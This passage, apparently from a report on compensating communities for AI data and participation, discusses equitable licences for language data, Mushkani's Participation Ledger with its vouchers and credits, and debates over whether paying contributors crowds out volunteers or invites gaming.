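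Licence fees can vary by user. *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) examines a licence for African language data that gives users in the Global South easier terms than richer users. Besides fairness, the argument for it is that if everyone gets the data on equal terms, a large company with plenty of computing power can release a product and take the market before a local developer has finished building one. The report, commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, found that only one dataset was using the licence in April 2026, so it is too early to know whether richer users will pay or go elsewhere.

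Shared ownership addresses Thuy's complaint about control by giving speakers a vote on whether to sell. Te Hiku Media, the Māori organisation behind the 300 hours of recordings made in 2018, uses a licence that gives access only to organisations that respect Māori values and pass benefits, which need not be cash, back to Māori people. Ownership may not pay any better than a licence, since a cooperative of 1,000 speakers with a profit of $10,000 would still have $10 for each of them.

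Dalal and colleagues suggest that contributors also have leverage because they can withhold or withdraw data that a company needs. They propose that the company estimate what it would pay to avoid that. Contributors have the most leverage when the data exists nowhere else and the company wants customers in their community. If the company does not care about a language, it can respond to a threat of withdrawal by leaving that language out.

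Jia and colleagues want the price of data to depend on how useful it is. A buyer would test a sample on a small model, estimate how much the data would improve the full model, and pay accordingly. The researchers present this as a research plan with many unsolved problems. One difficulty for marginalised groups is that the price would depend on what the buyer wants to improve. Oral histories in a language with 3,000 speakers may matter greatly to those speakers but hardly change a model's average score.

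These models combine well. A project could pay wages for the recording and transcription, let the community own the result, and put any licence fees into a fund that members control. Speakers and transcribers would then be paid right away, even if the result never sold.

### How the Participation Ledger works

In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a way to keep paying people as long as their contributions remain useful. The Participation Ledger is a shared record that links what people contributed to what changed in an AI system. Mushkani explains it with an invented city-planning example in which residents use an image generator to picture a new waterfront.

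1. At a workshop, residents notice that the pictures leave out continuous wheelchair paths. A facilitator enters their prompt and their reasons in the ledger, with the consent they gave, the payment terms and any limits on reuse.
2. The developers change the prompt template and the output filter, and link the change to the residents' entry.
3. The ledger also stores a test, made up of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that the residents defined. The current version of the generator passes.
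4. A later version fails the same test. A community steward issues a capability voucher, which pauses image generation in that organisation until the developers fix the fault.
5. The residents who contributed the test receive a participation credit for catching the failure.

A voucher gives its holder the power to stop something, but it can't be spent as money. A credit can't be spent either. It records that a contribution proved useful, and the organisation decides beforehand how much each kind of credit is worth. Suppose eight residents wrote the wheelchair test and the city pays $100 each time the test catches a failure. If it catches two in a year, each resident gets $25. If the city also pays $20 for each of twelve monthly runs, each resident gets another $30.

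Without the second payment, the residents would earn nothing from a system that kept passing its tests. Mushkani allows credits for scheduled test runs as well as failures. But the ledger does not show whether $55 a year is fair, and the city would be setting its own critics' pay.

The scheme is still a design. Mushkani checked that a standard data format could hold the entries, but has not tried the ledger in a working public service. The scheme would also apply only within the organisation that adopts it. A city could pause its own waterfront tool, but Thuy could not use a voucher to stop an overseas textbook publisher.

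Mushkani searched the public documents of four urban AI projects for the terms on which people took part. Only one project stated how it paid participants, though the other three may also have paid them, and none fully linked participants' contributions to particular changes. Mushkani had worked on at least three of the projects, so even people who care about participation can leave such details out.

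The organisation that owes the credits also employs the developers who record in the ledger which contributions led to which changes, so it can save money by leaving out a link. Better software cannot remove this weakness. Mushkani suggests a log that reveals later tampering, and would let community stewards co-sign changes or hold back a release that lacks particular links. The log would not reveal links that were never recorded, so the stewards would need enough time and technical knowledge to notice what was missing.

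### Disputes about payment

**Payment may drive volunteers away.** People who moderate a forum out of loyalty may feel differently once it becomes a badly paid job. An experiment outside computing gives this idea some support. Mellström and Johannesson (2008), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, offered some people in Sweden about $7 to become blood donors. The offer made no significant difference among men, but it cut the number of willing women by almost half. When people could choose to give the $7 to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared.

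Giving blood takes about an hour, and $7 would not have mattered much to most of those donors, so the result may not apply to people who moderate abuse for 19 hours a month. In World Wide Dishes, the lack of money made ambassadors reluctant to ask people they knew for help, which suggests that not paying can also discourage participation. A community can't tell from these studies how its own volunteers would respond to pay, but one with several moderation teams could pay some of them first and compare how many people stayed. The charity option is worth copying. A project could offer everyone a fee and let people give theirs to a common fund if they prefer.

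**Paying people by the number of contributions encourages them to game the count.** World Wide Dishes published a leaderboard of countries by number of dishes. This was harmless fun, but if each dish had earned $5, some people would have entered the same stew several times with different vegetables. Mushkani expects similar behaviour with credits and suggests caps, quality checks and a rule that a test earns nothing until it has survived several releases. These measures would probably stop the crudest tricks, but they would also delay payment to honest contributors and limit the most productive ones, and someone would have to be paid to do the checks. Hourly wages avoid most of these problems but rely on people to report their hours honestly.

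**The organisation that gets paid may not speak for the community.** A verified organisation can sell recordings without having asked the speakers how to spend the proceeds. Even a fair-minded seller may not know who belongs to the community. In World Wide Dishes, 101 of the 765 dishes belonged to more than one region, and the team refused to decide which country a dish came from. Licence fees would have forced it to decide, and might have caused disputes between neighbours.

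Representatives paid by a company may also hesitate to criticise it. A community can reduce this risk by choosing its own representatives, limiting how long they serve and publishing what they earn. It should also keep payment for work separate from authority to speak for the community. Paying a woman $20 an hour to label photographs does not entitle a company to claim that her community approves of the product.

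Nor does a fee settle Berenstain's objection to compelling marginalised people to explain their oppression, if they cannot safely refuse the job.

**Unpaid work favours people with time to spare.** If only volunteers write the rules, the rules will reflect the lives of people who have time to volunteer. A single mother working two jobs may know a lot about the abuse a filter misses, but she is unlikely to have a free evening. For marginalised communities, this seems to matter more than the risk that pay will put off some volunteers, because it affects whose knowledge gets into the tool.

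Payment only partly solves this problem, since attendance fell even at Ocean View's paid workshops. A project that wants people like that single mother to take part may need to spend some of its budget on childcare, shorter sessions and bus fares, even if that means paying each person less.
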